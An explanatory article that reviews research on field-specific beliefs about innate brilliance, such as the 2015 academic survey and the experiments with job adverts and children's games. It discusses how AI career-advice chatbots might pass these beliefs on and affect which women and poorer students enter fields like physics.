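# How AI Career Advice Could Influence Who Enters a Field Through Beliefs About Innate Ability

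## What are beliefs about innate ability, and how could a chatbot pass them on?

Field-specific ability beliefs are beliefs about how far success in a field depends on exceptional intellectual ability rather than hard work alone. Many people think of physics, mathematics and philosophy as fields for the brilliant. Psychologists have spent about a decade studying whether that idea helps explain why few women enter them. Students pick up the idea from teachers, parents and films, and may now also pick it up from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which many of them ask what to study and what work to look for. These chatbots run on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from human writing to produce text.

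In an invented example, a 17-year-old tells a chatbot that she enjoys physics, gets good marks in it and wonders whether to study it at university. The chatbot might reply, "Go for it! Physics rewards people with a natural gift for seeing how things work, and your marks show that you have one." Or it might reply, "Go for it! Physics rewards people who keep practising on hard problems, and your marks show that you do."

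Both answers are warm and recommend physics. Software that scores text for how positive it sounds would probably rate them about the same. They differ in their ability framing, which is what a text states or implies about whether success in a field comes from talent or from effort and training. This difference may not affect her at all that day, but it could matter in her second term at university, when she gets stuck on a problem sheet. If she believed the answer about gifts, she has reason to suspect that she has reached the limit of hers, whereas the answer about practice would give her reason to practise more.

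### Measuring the belief

Psychologists place beliefs about innate ability on a continuum, as described in *The Brilliance–Belonging Model*, a research review by Bauer, Poddar and colleagues (2025). At one end, people think hard work and persistence are enough to succeed in a field. People at the other end may still think effort matters, but they believe success also takes exceptional intellectual ability, or "brilliance".

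The standard questionnaire has four items. In *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance*, Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie (2015) gave it to 307 American adults recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated ten fields from a list of thirty. Two items emphasize talent, stating that a top scholar in the field needs "a special aptitude that just can't be taught" and that hard work fails without an innate gift. The other two emphasize effort, stating that "anyone can become a top scholar" with enough dedication and that motivation and sustained effort matter most, with raw ability second.

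People answer each item on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers reverse the two effort items by subtracting each answer from 8, so that a higher number means more emphasis on talent, and then average all four items. Someone who gives physics a 6 and a 5 on the talent items and a 2 and a 3 on the effort items gets 6, 5, 6 and 5 after reversal, for a score of 5.5. The score for physics is the average across everyone who rated it. Answers to the four items were highly consistent with one another, with an internal reliability of 0.90 out of a maximum of 1.

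In the two surveys that Meyer and colleagues ran, people who had taken a college class in a field gave average ratings between about 3.2 and 3.9, below the scale's midpoint of 4. A "brilliance field" is therefore one that scores high compared with other fields, even if most people don't agree with the talent items. Some of the questionnaire's items are also about *top* scholars, whereas a seventeen-year-old mostly wants to know whether she would cope with the degree and enjoy it. An adviser could sincerely believe that winning a Nobel Prize takes innate talent but that a physics degree can be earned through study.

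Within a culture, people largely agree about which fields need brilliance, and they learn these beliefs early. Bauer and colleagues cite work in which American children in the first four grades rated being "super smart" as more important for mathematics than for reading or writing. Researchers have found similar beliefs in Canada, Germany, Singapore and Switzerland. The review takes no position on whether these beliefs are true, but people act on them either way.

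### Two neighbouring beliefs

A person can hold any one of three beliefs about ability and reject the other two. "Physics takes brilliance" is a field-specific ability belief. "Men are more often brilliant than women" is a brilliance stereotype, a cultural belief that brilliance is more common in some groups. "Anyone can become more intelligent" expresses a growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their intellectual ability.

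Brilliance stereotypes mostly favour men over women, people from richer families over people from poorer ones, and White people over people of colour. In studies that Bauer and colleagues review, American girls aged six and seven were less likely than boys of the same age to see their own gender as "really, really smart", but there was no such gap at age five. However, young children in China and the United States rated Asian women as more brilliant than Asian men, and six-year-olds in the United States rated Black women above Black men. Bauer and colleagues find no solid evidence that any of these groups has more potential for brilliance than another.

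Growth mindset is easy to confuse with a field-specific ability belief, since both concern talent and effort. But a student may believe both that physics demands an exceptional mind and that she can develop one. In questionnaire studies, the two beliefs appear as separate traits, and each helps predict differences in motivation and achievement that the other does not. A chatbot could therefore tell every student "your brain can grow" and still leave them with the impression that physics is for geniuses.

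The early questionnaires measured two ideas at once, that a field needs *exceptional* ability and that people are *born* with it, because their talent items referred to an "innate" gift and to aptitude that nobody can teach. Someone who thought that physics requires a rare mind, but one that years of training can produce, would not have known how to answer. Findings from these items are therefore best read as being about both ideas together. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and note that more recent measures are worded without any assumption about where brilliance comes from. Below, "brilliance" means exceptional intellectual ability, which many people, though not all, believe is inborn.

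### From an answer to a career

For a chatbot's wording to affect who becomes a physicist, five things have to happen in a row:

1. The model's answer implies a belief about ability, for instance that physics takes a natural gift.
2. The user absorbs that belief, or becomes surer of it.
3. The user's interest in the field changes.
4. A choice changes: a course, a degree, a job application.
5. The change is larger in some groups than in others.

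The worry about who enters the field depends on every link holding. The fifth link, that the effect is unequal, is easy to forget. If talk of genius put off every student equally, physics would have fewer students but the same mix of them, which might be a loss but would not be unfair to any group. Bauer and colleagues argue that the effect is unequal because the two kinds of belief combine. A student who hears that physics needs brilliance, and who has grown up hearing that people like her are seldom brilliant, may conclude that she does not belong there. They define belonging as the perception, by the student or the people around her, that she fits in and that others value her.

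The evidence for different parts of this chain comes from separate research. Psychologists have run experiments on how people react to researcher-written messages about brilliance. Computer scientists have examined what models write, usually without a student reading it. Connecting the two requires an inference, and the case for the whole chain depends a good deal on how far one trusts that inference.

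An AI career adviser (any chatbot that people use for advice on studies or work, whether general-purpose or built for guidance) could influence who enters a field in two ways. The first is uniform framing, where every user gets the same message about ability. For example, the chatbot tells both boys and girls that physics rewards natural talent, but the message affects them differently because they hold different stereotypes about themselves. The second is differential advice, where the chatbot treats people differently, for example by suggesting physics to a boy and biology to a girl with the same marks and interests.

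A researcher can check whether a model advises groups differently by sending it pairs of requests that differ only in, for example, the user's gender, and comparing the answers. This method, called a counterfactual audit, would find no problem with a chatbot that told everyone that physics is for the gifted, because the paired answers would match.

To advise users differently, a chatbot must also have or infer some information about them, and students often provide it. One girl of 16 or 17 gave British researchers this example of a typical question: "Based on everything you know about me, where should I apply for university?"

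### How many people ask

That example comes from UCAS's *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026). In November 2025, UCAS, the charity that handles university applications in the United Kingdom, surveyed more than 4,000 of its registered users, who were future applicants, current applicants and first-year undergraduates. Of those who used AI at all, 48% (a little over 40% of everyone surveyed) had used it to explore opportunities in higher education, such as courses, university life or where to study. Careers and pathways ranked fourth among the topics they had asked about, behind course information, recommendations of universities and courses, and entry requirements.

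American figures are similar. EAB, a company that sells recruitment services to colleges, surveyed 5,095 high school students in October and November 2025 for *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026). AI tools were among the resources that 46% had used to gather information about colleges, up from 26% in spring 2025. Among students who had used AI for any purpose, 36% had used it for "advice", a category that covered counselling and recommendations of any kind. One student had asked for a personality quiz to find out "what I'd be best at doing with my future", which comes close to asking about natural gifts. The sample was 72% female and mostly in the last year of school, so it does not represent American teenagers as a whole.

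Choosing a college is a different decision from choosing a field, and fewer surveys have asked about careers directly. Prospects, the graduate careers service of the British education body Jisc, asked the clearest question in its 2025 survey. Prospects' *A tenth of graduates change careers due to AI* reports that nearly a fifth of respondents had used tools like ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot as a source of careers advice, and 84% of those rated them as helpful. The survey covered over 4,000 students and graduates, according to *A fifth of graduates use AI tools for ‘careers advice’*, a notice from the Career Development Institute (CDI). For the 2026 edition, Prospects surveyed 4,990 people in January and February, and Prospects Luminate's *1 in 5 graduates apply for more than 100 jobs* (2026) reports that 73% had used AI somewhere in the application process. That figure covers help with CVs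 and cover letters, by which point applicants have mostly chosen a field.

*Young people turn to AI & social media for career advice*, a 2026 report by the accountancy firm BDO, found that 29% of the 2,000 people aged 18 to 25 it surveyed in the United Kingdom used AI tools to inform career decisions. *A quarter of Gen Zers have followed ChatGPT's career advice* (Coacci, 2025) cites a study at Southeastern Oklahoma State University in which 42% of young professionals had used an AI tool to find their career. The article gives neither the sample size nor the question's wording, so the British surveys deserve more weight.

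It seems that between a fifth and a third of young people in the United Kingdom had asked a chatbot career questions by 2025 or early 2026, and that nearly half of those choosing a university or college, there and in the United States, had used one in their search. These uses could grow, since many more young people use AI for other things. In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29, 51% used AI at least weekly and 19% never used it.

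Students who ask AI for advice don't necessarily follow it. Only 10% of the AI users in the UCAS survey trusted AI with important decisions, but 18% of students in the EAB survey said they had dropped a college from their list because of the results of an AI search. People may also absorb assumptions about a field from an adviser they would never follow blindly, and neither survey measured that.

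### The shortage of human advisers

Part of a chatbot's appeal is that it is available when a school counsellor may not be. The American School Counselor Association (ASCA) recommends one counsellor for every 250 students, but it calculates from federal data that the United States had one for every 371 in 2024–25. K-12 Dive reported that high schools met the recommendation for the first time that year, with between 195 and 224 students per counsellor, while elementary and middle schools had between 571 and 694. The shortage is therefore worst at the ages when children are still forming their ideas about who is clever and what clever people do.

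Almost a quarter of American schools had no counsellor in 2021–22, according to The Markup's *AI Chatbots Can Cushion the High School Counselor Shortage*, and students at schools that do have counsellors cannot always get a meeting. At one Californian charter school, the keenest early users of a purpose-built advice chatbot were ninth and tenth graders, whose counsellors were busy with students about to graduate. Commercial chatbots can reach far more students than one school has. CollegeVine's co-founder told The Markup that millions had used Ivy, the company's free AI counsellor for high school students. By comparison, a human counsellor who thinks that physics is for the gifted can pass the idea on to a few hundred students a year.

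BDO's *Young people still face unequal access to careers advice and work experience* reports that only one in three of the young people it surveyed in the United Kingdom had access to a careers adviser. Those from poorer backgrounds were more likely to rely on digital sources, including social media and AI, than on family networks and teachers. Brilliance stereotypes disfavour this group, among others, so the students with the most reason to doubt their own brilliance may have the fewest people around to tell them otherwise.

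## Do fields that prize brilliance have fewer women and minorities?

The share of women among new researchers varies widely, even between neighbouring fields. In the United States in 2011, women earned 54% of doctorates in molecular biology but 18% in physics, according to national figures that Meyer and colleagues compiled. Outside the sciences, they earned 77% in art history, 31% in philosophy and 16% in music theory and composition. Beliefs about brilliance might account for this variation because people can hold them about any field, whereas an explanation that applies only to science can't account for philosophy or music.

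### The survey of academics

Leslie, Cimpian, Meyer and Freeland tested this idea in *Expectations of Brilliance Underlie Gender Distributions Across Academic Disciplines*, which *Science* published in January 2015. They surveyed about 1,820 professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students in 30 disciplines at nine American research universities. Twelve of the disciplines were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and 18 were in the social sciences and humanities. Each person answered the four talent-and-effort items only about their own field, once with their own opinion and once with what they thought their colleagues believed.

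Fields with higher scores had a smaller share of women among their new PhDs. The correlation was −0.60, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 would mean that the share of women fell in a perfectly straight line as the emphasis on brilliance rose. The beliefs statistically accounted for roughly a third of the variation between fields (0.36, the square of −0.60). The relationship was about as strong within STEM (−0.64) as within the social sciences and humanities (−0.62), so it didn't just reflect a difference between STEM and other fields.

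The scores also correlate with the words students use to describe their instructors. *Field-Specific Ability Beliefs as an Explanation for Gender Differences* (Hannak, Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which reused the scores, cites an analysis of 14 million anonymous reviews of university instructors. Students used the words "brilliant" and "genius" more often in fields whose members had emphasized talent (a correlation of 0.62).

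Leslie and colleagues expected the same pattern for African Americans, whom American stereotypes also portray as less brilliant, and they found it. The correlation between a field's score and the share of its doctorates earned by African Americans was −0.53, according to Bailey, Horacek and colleagues (2019), in *STEM/Non-STEM Divide Structures Undergraduate Beliefs About Gender and Talent in Academia*. But when Bailey and colleagues compared undergraduates' beliefs with similar doctorate figures, the correlation was −0.01. Most later research and argument has been about women, so there is much less evidence on minorities.

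Researchers had already proposed other reasons why some fields have few women, and Leslie and colleagues tested three of them:

- **Working hours.** Women might avoid fields that demand very long hours.
- **Selectivity.** Fields that admit only people from the extreme top of the ability range might have fewer women, if men are more common at that extreme.
- **Systemizing versus empathizing.** Women might prefer work that depends on understanding people to work that depends on analysing systems.

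They put all three rival explanations into a regression with the belief score, to estimate how strongly each factor goes with the share of women when the others are held constant. When a field's belief score was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between fields), its share of women was 0.56 standard deviations lower. None of the three rival explanations made a statistically significant difference, meaning one too large to put down easily to chance. Two economists, Ginther and Kahn, later reproduced these results in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”* (2015).

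### Is it really about mathematics?

Ginther and Kahn reproduced that result to challenge it. Physics and mathematics are seen as requiring brilliance and have few women, but they also involve a lot of math. Perhaps women are less likely to choose mathematical fields, and people in those fields happen to think ability is innate, in which case the belief would accompany the gender gap without causing it.

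To test this, they used scores from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many applicants to American graduate schools take. Across the 28 of 30 fields they could match to scores, the share of women had a correlation of −0.79 with applicants' average mathematics score and −0.58 with the belief score. Leslie and colleagues had also checked GRE scores, but for 18 fields and with mathematics, verbal and writing scores combined into one number, and had found no significant relationship. A combined score can hide the effect of mathematics because applicants in philosophy or literature offset lower mathematics scores with higher verbal scores.

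The table shows some of the fields in the dispute, with doctorate figures from Meyer and colleagues and test scores from Ginther and Kahn.

| Field | Women's share of US doctorates, 2011 | Average GRE mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 22% | 160 |
| Mathematics | 29% | 162 |
| Philosophy | 31% | 153 |
| Economics | 34% | 159 |
| Classics | 42% | 149 |
| Molecular biology | 54% | 153 |
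| Education | 69% | 148 |
| Art history | 77% | 149 |

Mathematics scores explain much of the difference in women's representation between fields, but philosophy has far fewer women than molecular biology despite having the same average score, and classics has fewer than art history despite the same match in scores. A few pairs of fields are weak evidence, so both sides relied on regressions.

Ginther and Kahn added the mathematics score, the verbal score and the ratio of the two to the original regression. They included the ratio because earlier research suggested that people choose careers partly by what they are *relatively* good at. With these added, the coefficient for brilliance beliefs shrank from −0.51 to −0.16 and was no longer significant. Fields had between 8 and 143 respondents, and when Ginther and Kahn gave more weight to fields with more respondents, the coefficient shrank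 further to −0.03. They concluded that academics' beliefs about innate ability were irrelevant.

Cimpian and Leslie, in *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions”* (2015), objected to the three added measures. A regression can separate the effects of two factors only to the extent that they vary independently, and a ratio of two scores hardly varies independently of those scores. The variance inflation factor measures how much less precise an estimate becomes because its predictors overlap. A common upper limit is 10, and the averages in the disputed regressions were above 1,100. One coefficient, taken literally, also implies that raising a field's ratio by one standard deviation would lower its share of women by more than 17 standard deviations, which is many times the whole range between fields.

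Cimpian and Leslie then ran 22 regressions with less overlap, using different combinations of GRE measures. Brilliance beliefs were significant in all of them, with coefficients between −0.37 and −0.57. Mathematics scores still mattered, though. In the simplest regression that included both, the coefficient was −0.63 for the mathematics score and −0.37 for beliefs.

The reply rebuts the claim that beliefs are irrelevant, since that claim came from regressions that could not have separated the factors. It is less convincing as proof that beliefs matter independently. The 22 regressions all use the same 28 fields, so they are not 22 separate pieces of evidence, and at least four are the same model written in different ways. Those four give an identical coefficient for beliefs because, in a regression that includes the mathematics and verbal scores, replacing either score with the difference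 between them adds no information.

The two sides' results are also closer than their conclusions. When Ginther and Kahn dropped the troublesome ratio in one analysis, the coefficient for beliefs was −0.32, which was not significant (p = 0.13, meaning chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 13% of the time). Cimpian and Leslie's most similar weighted regression gave a significant coefficient of −0.40 (p = 0.036). Ginther and Kahn weighted fields by number of respondents, while Cimpian and Leslie weighted them by how much the respondents in each field agreed. With a third weighting method, Cimpian and Leslie report p-values of up to 0.063, just over the usual cut-off of 0.05. Whether the coefficient for beliefs is significant therefore depends partly on how the fields are weighted.

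This is about what one should expect from 28 data points. The largest regressions had eight predictors, or 3.5 fields per predictor. The test scores are also coarser than they look, since biochemistry, molecular biology and evolutionary biology all received the same scores from one broad category. Data this limited can show that brilliance beliefs and mathematics are both associated with having few women, but not precisely how much each one explains.

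Data from more fields would not fully settle the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about what the mathematics scores mean. Cimpian and Leslie point out that many people think mathematics itself depends on raw talent. If that belief puts girls off mathematics, it lowers their scores, and holding scores constant removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. If the scores instead reflect differences unrelated to such beliefs, holding them constant is correct, but the regressions would look the same in either case.

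Ginther and Kahn doubted that university staff's beliefs about ability keep women out, but they did not dismiss such beliefs altogether. They put more blame on the stereotypes that teachers and parents pass on to young children. Their explanation fits career advice better than the original theory does, since most people get advice about a field long before they meet a professor in it.

### What people outside the field believe

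Leslie and colleagues surveyed academics, whom most seventeen-year-olds never talk to. Meyer and colleagues found nearly the same relationship when they surveyed ordinary American adults. The correlation between a field's belief score and its share of women was −0.59 in their first survey and −0.63 in their second, which had 302 respondents.

In the first survey, the correlation was stronger for the beliefs of people who had taken a college class in the field (−0.67) than for those of people who had not (−0.51). The beliefs of people without a class also had no further predictive value once the researchers accounted for whether the field was in STEM. These people seemed to believe generally that science takes talent, while people who had taken classes made finer distinctions, for example between philosophy and psychology.

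The second survey also asked how much mathematical and verbal ability each field requires. With those answers held constant, the brilliance beliefs of people who had taken a class were still related to women's share in the expected direction, but the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085). Beliefs about mathematical and verbal ability were even weaker predictors. The analysis had only 27 usable fields, so it faces the same difficulty as the GRE dispute. People also tended to think that brilliance fields involve solitary, competitive work, and this impression statistically accounted for part of the link with women's share. Students who hear a field described in terms of genius may therefore draw conclusions about its daily work, as well as about whether they are clever enough.

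The beliefs of students, who are the ones choosing a field, fit the pattern less well. Bailey and colleagues surveyed 1,075 American undergraduates about 42 fields, using one of the original talent items. Among those who saw the standard version of the survey, the belief that a field requires talent had a correlation of −0.47 with women's share of its doctorates. But the correlation was close to zero within STEM fields (−0.13) and within the other fields (−0.10), so the overall figure mostly reflected the difference between the two groups.

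According to the original theory, students absorb the beliefs of the academics who teach them. If so, final-year students should differ from first-years, but Bailey and colleagues found no sign of a difference. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that college classes sharpen people's beliefs. The sample came mostly from two colleges in New York State, and a single item is a cruder measure than four. The estimates within each group are also imprecise. For STEM fields, the plausible range ran from −0.55 to +0.35, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

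In *Beliefs in “Brilliance” and Belonging Uncertainty in Male and Female STEM Students*, Deiglmayr, Stern and Schubert (2019) surveyed 1,291 first-year students at ETH Zurich, a leading Swiss technical university. On average, students in all five subjects leaned towards rejecting the idea that success requires brilliance. The belief was strongest in physics (3.89 on the 7-point scale) and mathematics (3.87), and weakest in mechanical engineering (3.51). But physics and mathematics had the highest shares of women, at 19% and 25% of students, compared with 12% in mechanical engineering. This is the reverse of the American pattern, and it suggests that, among these subjects, the belief is stronger in the more mathematical ones.

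Five subjects are too few to calculate a meaningful correlation. Deiglmayr and colleagues also asked about succeeding in one's studies, whereas the American survey questions were about becoming a *top scholar*. And everyone in the sample had already chosen a STEM subject, so the study missed people whom talk of brilliance had put off STEM at school.

The Swiss survey offers some support for the idea that these beliefs affect women differently. Women believed slightly more strongly than men that brilliance was necessary (3.85 against 3.61), and were less sure that they belonged at the university. Students who held this belief more strongly tended to feel less sure of belonging, though the correlation was small (0.19) and about the same for both sexes. The correlation could also arise because students who struggle in their first term decide both that the subject takes a gift and that they are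 in the wrong place.

Comparing philosophy with psychology is one way to reduce the problem of mathematics. The two subjects share a history and overlap in topics such as the mind and moral decisions, but women are a minority in philosophy and a large majority in psychology. For *Brilliance Beliefs, Not Mindsets, Explain Inverse Gender Gaps in Psychology and Philosophy*, Maranges, Iannuccilli and colleagues surveyed 467 undergraduates taking classes in these subjects in the United States and Canada. Women who thought of themselves as less brilliant were more likely to be studying psychology, the subject that people think needs less brilliance. Men's views of their own brilliance did not predict their choice, and growth mindset did not predict it for either sex. The students had already enrolled when they were surveyed, so the study can't show whether the women's self-doubt came before their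 choice.

Most career advice is about jobs outside universities, where the evidence is even weaker. *Representation at Work* (Novick, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, surveyed 103 American adults about 60 occupations, most of them non-academic. Brilliance beliefs were only modestly related to the actual share of women in each job. For example, few women work as security guards, painters or firefighters, though these jobs are not generally thought to require brilliance. Brilliance beliefs no longer predicted women's share once Novick accounted for how much people felt they would belong in each job. This result could still fit the theory, which holds that brilliance beliefs affect representation through people's sense of belonging.

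### Following people from field to field

All of these studies compare fields at a single moment, so they can't show whether a field with few women fails to attract them or attracts them and then loses them. Hannak and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by following individual careers in ORCID, an international registry where researchers have public profiles listing their degrees and jobs.

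They sorted each person's entries by date to find changes of field. Someone with a bachelor's degree in sociology and a doctorate in computer science counts as leaving sociology and entering computer science. They inferred gender from first names, dropping about 19% of names as too ambiguous. They took each field's brilliance score from the 2015 survey. They found 86,879 people who had changed fields at least once. To study departures, they added people who had stayed in their field, for a total of 364,355.

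Among people changing fields, women were much less likely to enter a field if its members prized brilliance, while men were slightly more likely to. Women were also 5 percentage points more likely to leave a field one standard deviation above the average brilliance score than a field one standard deviation below it. For men, the difference was 0.7 points. The pattern held in North America, Latin America, Europe and Asia, and before and after 2000.

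Part of the explanation may be how colleagues treat women. The 2015 survey also asked academics whether their field was welcoming to women and whether women faced extra challenges in it. These answers accounted for about 34% of the gender difference in entering fields that prize brilliance and 40% of the difference in leaving them. A student who avoids physics might therefore be right about how physicists would treat her, even if she underestimates her ability.

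Hannak and colleagues also found that women left STEM fields more often than men did, but this difference disappeared after accounting for beliefs about brilliance. Women were still less likely to enter STEM fields after the same adjustment, so something besides these beliefs affects entry, which is the decision career advice mostly concerns.

The huge number of people makes the results look more certain than they are. There are hundreds of thousands of careers but only 30 belief scores, so anything else that distinguishes brilliance fields from the rest could explain the results. The researchers controlled for STEM and, in a further check, for the three rival explanations from 2015, but not for GRE mathematics scores. The belief scores also come from a single American survey, while many of the career moves happened years earlier or in other countries. The data show the order in which people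 changed fields, but not whether a field's beliefs came before its shortage of women. A registry of researchers also leaves out anyone who gave up on physics at school.

### Which came first?

Suppose that a survey covers two equally difficult fields. Field A has a brilliance score of 5, and 20% of its students are women. Field B has a score of 3, and 60% of its students are women. There are at least two ways this could have happened:

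- **Beliefs shaped the field.** Professors in field A have always told students that only the gifted succeed. Many women have grown up hearing that genius is male, so they choose field B.
- **The field shaped beliefs.** Field A used to lead to jobs that were closed to women, so it filled up with men. People who associate men with genius looked at field A, saw men, and concluded that it must take genius.

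The survey results are the same in both cases. Adding more fields with the same histories would make the correlation more certain but wouldn't show which history is true. Both could be true, with the belief keeping women out and their absence sustaining it.

Meyer and colleagues tried to rule out the second history, in which people come to believe a field requires brilliance because it is full of men. They asked people to guess the share of women in each field. If people infer the need for brilliance from the number of men, their beliefs shouldn't predict the real share of women once their guesses are held constant. Beliefs still predicted it among people who had taken a college class in the field, but not among people who hadn't. This counts against the simplest version of the second history, but a person can pick up from parents or films a belief that originally formed because a field was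 full of men, whatever she now guesses about its numbers.

Bailey and colleagues found another problem with that simple version. Students who saw the real gender ratios rated the non-STEM fields with more women as needing *more* talent, although wanting to appear unprejudiced may have influenced their ratings. Hannak and colleagues raise a different possibility, that prejudice comes first and members of a field then talk about brilliance to justify it.

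If beliefs about brilliance keep women out of a field, an adviser who tells every student that physics is for the gifted makes the imbalance worse. If the beliefs are only a by-product of the imbalance, the same remark might be wrong but fairly harmless. To find out which explanation is closer to the truth, researchers have to change what people hear about a field while keeping everything else about it the same.

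## Does saying that a field needs brilliance put people off?

Researchers can test whether asking for brilliance puts people off by changing only what an advert says the work requires. Bian, Leslie, Murphy and Cimpian ran six such experiments for *Messages about Brilliance Undermine Women's Interest in Educational and Professional Opportunities* (2018). Participants read that a made-up university subject, internship or job called for either brilliance or dedication. Women were less interested when the description emphasized brilliance, but men's interest did not fall.

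Such experiments use blunt wording. Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026), in *Gender representation begets gender representation*, adapted the job adverts for their own research. Their brilliance advert asks for "high IQ, superior reasoning skills, and a knack for big, bold ideas", and mentions "natural intelligence". The dedication advert asks for a "strong work ethic" and "consistent effort to achieve goals".

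In the surveys of academic fields, the effect of brilliance beliefs was hard to separate from the effects of mathematics, working hours and a history of excluding women. A made-up job has no such history. If women are also randomly assigned to read one of two adverts for it, the two groups should be about equally good at mathematics and equally willing to work long hours. Any difference in their interest should then come from the advert.

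Bian and her colleagues also varied whether the text described brilliance as fixed or as something people can develop. The gap between women and men remained either way, according to a 2025 review by Bauer and colleagues. Women seem to react to the demand for brilliance itself. The early questionnaires could not separate that demand from the idea that people are born brilliant. A chatbot that told a female student "physics takes a brilliant mind, but you can build one" might therefore still put her off.

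### What goes through the reader's mind

Women were more anxious than men about opportunities said to require brilliance, and less confident that they could succeed. They also felt less similar to the people who would do the job and less suited to its requirements. The researchers treated these last two judgements as signs of belonging, and they statistically explained part of the gender gap in interest.

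The experiments are strong evidence that telling women a job needs brilliance lowers their interest in it, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers controlled which advert people read, so they can be confident that the advert changed how similar women felt to the other employees. They also observed that people who felt less similar were less interested, but they did not control the feeling of similarity itself. Someone who dislikes the sound of a job for some other reason might well report afterwards that she has little in common with the people who do it.

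Participants rated how much they worried that people at the company would judge them by their gender, but this worry did not account for women's greater anxiety. Bauer and colleagues suggest that women's own doubts may matter more than the prejudice they expect from others, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

### Girls of six and seven

Adults' reactions to an advert might reflect decades of experience with real employers, but young children have much less of that experience. In experiments from 2017, Bian and other colleagues introduced children to an unfamiliar game. When they described it as one for children who "are really, really smart", girls aged six and seven were less interested in it than boys. When they described it as one for children who "try really, really hard", girls and boys were equally interested. Bauer and colleagues cite a similar result from South Korea.

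The difference was especially large among girls who believed that boys are more often brilliant, as one would expect if the message works by combining with a stereotype. That explanation also fits the ages involved, since American girls begin to rate their own gender as less brilliant at about six. However, researchers can't randomly assign children to believe a stereotype, so this part of the result is correlational even though it comes from an experiment.

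The game experiments make some explanations for the adult results less likely. Long working hours or accounts of how physicists treat women could put adults off a field, but they don't explain why six-year-old girls avoid a game. Still, a girl who turns down a game loses nothing and can change her mind the next day, whereas a choice of school subjects is harder to undo and comes years later, after many other influences.

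### Why the same words affect people differently

If an adviser tells a boy and a girl that physics takes brilliance, both have to work out whether they are brilliant enough. This is hard to judge. A student knows roughly how many hours she has worked and what marks she got, but good marks could come from brilliance, effort or an easy exam. So she may rely on what people generally assume about students like her.

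Bauer and colleagues call this idea the Brilliance–Belonging Model, which combines field-specific ability beliefs with brilliance stereotypes. The stereotype that men are more often brilliant would have little bearing on who studies physics if people thought physics only took practice. Combined with the belief that physics requires brilliance, it suggests that women are less likely to fit in.

In the model, this conclusion affects students mainly through their own doubts and through how other people treat them, and a competitive atmosphere makes both worse.

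#### The student's own doubts

A student may believe that she doesn't belong, or that other people think she doesn't. Bauer and colleagues expect both beliefs to raise her anxiety, lower her confidence and spoil her enjoyment of the subject. They connect this with a long-standing theory of motivation, which holds that people pursue activities they value and expect to do well in. Talk of brilliance can make a student less hopeful of succeeding, and it can also make the subject seem less worthwhile if she expects to feel out of place for years.

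Evidence from schools is consistent with this. In one American sample of first and second graders, girls who thought that mathematics requires brilliance were less confident in it relative to boys. Among German high school students, girls who held this belief more strongly enjoyed mathematics less, even when compared with girls who had similar earlier marks, but boys showed no such relationship. Comparing girls with similar marks makes it less likely that the pattern arose because girls who struggle with mathematics come to dislike it and also decide that it takes a gift. It does not rule out other influences, such as a teacher who makes the subject both dull and intimidating.

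The more strongly American high school students believed that a science or technology field required brilliance, the less interested girls were in pursuing it relative to boys. This relationship was stronger among students who had taken more classes in these subjects. Bauer and colleagues take this as a sign that girls' doubts grow with first-hand exposure. If so, bad experiences in physics lessons, for example, could explain part of what looks like an effect of believing that the field requires brilliance.

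Students from poorer families face a similar stereotype. In 2023, Bauer and co-authors asked university students in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany to imagine attending a university that prized brilliance or one that prized effort. Poorer students expected to feel more anxious than richer students did at the university that prized brilliance, partly because they saw themselves as less talented.

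The researchers also let students choose between easier and harder problems. Students from poorer backgrounds preferred easier problems than richer students did in the brilliance setting, but the two groups chose similarly in the effort setting. This result deserves more attention than most of the ratings in this literature because it is based on what students did. Someone who repeatedly picks easier problems gets less practice at hard ones, and may then get marks that seem to confirm their doubts.

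Bauer and Job later looked at gender and family background together, surveying 1,210 university students in Germany and 390 in the United States, according to Neuroscience News. In the German study, women who were the first in their families to go to university rated their own talent lower than any other group did. In the American study, such women had more academic worries and were less likely to take on intellectually challenging exercises. Their low opinion of their own talent statistically accounted for the difference. But the students already held this opinion, so the findings show who is likely to be vulnerable to talk of brilliance, not what effect such talk has.

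People who have made it into a field can still doubt their ability. Psychologists use the term "impostor phenomenon" for the feeling that one is less competent than one's position requires and has fooled everyone else. Behavioral Scientist's *How Social Milieu Fosters the Impostor Phenomenon* describes a study of academics in which women, but not men, had stronger impostor feelings the more they thought their field emphasized brilliance. These feelings were strongest among women from underrepresented minorities who thought their field valued brilliance.

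The relationship for women was small. A one standard deviation increase in a field's perceived emphasis on brilliance went with a 0.11 standard deviation increase in impostor feelings. This is also a correlation between two things the same person reported, and a woman who feels like an impostor may start to believe that everyone around her is a genius. But the study did not include women who had already left academia because of talk of brilliance, which could make the relationship look weaker than it is.

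#### How other people treat them

Even a girl who has never doubted herself could lose out if her teachers or future colleagues doubt her. In the first experiment in *Evidence of bias against girls and women* (Bian, Cimpian and Leslie, 2018), 347 participants referred people for a job, and about half of them read that the job called for high intellectual ability. Participants referred fewer women than men for jobs that emphasized brilliance, but not for other jobs.

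Similarly, when children aged five to seven picked teammates for a game meant for "really, really smart" players, they chose girls less often than children who had heard no such message. These experiments matter for career advice because suggesting candidates for a job is much like suggesting jobs to a candidate. The message about brilliance changed whom people suggested, regardless of what the women themselves might have wanted.

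Outside the laboratory, the evidence is less direct. American parents and mentors of young chess players rated girls' potential lower than boys', especially if they thought success in chess takes brilliance. In Germany, pupils who struggled with mathematics enjoyed it less if their primary school teacher thought the subject needs brilliance. For students from poorer or minority backgrounds, Bauer and colleagues mostly rely on general evidence of unequal treatment. For example, American schools nominate these students for gifted programmes less often than other students with comparable test scores. This is evidence of a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that beliefs about brilliance cause it.

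The argument also has a gap in the middle. According to the model, people treat some students worse *because* they think these students don't belong, but Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that no study has directly measured whether teachers or peers think this.

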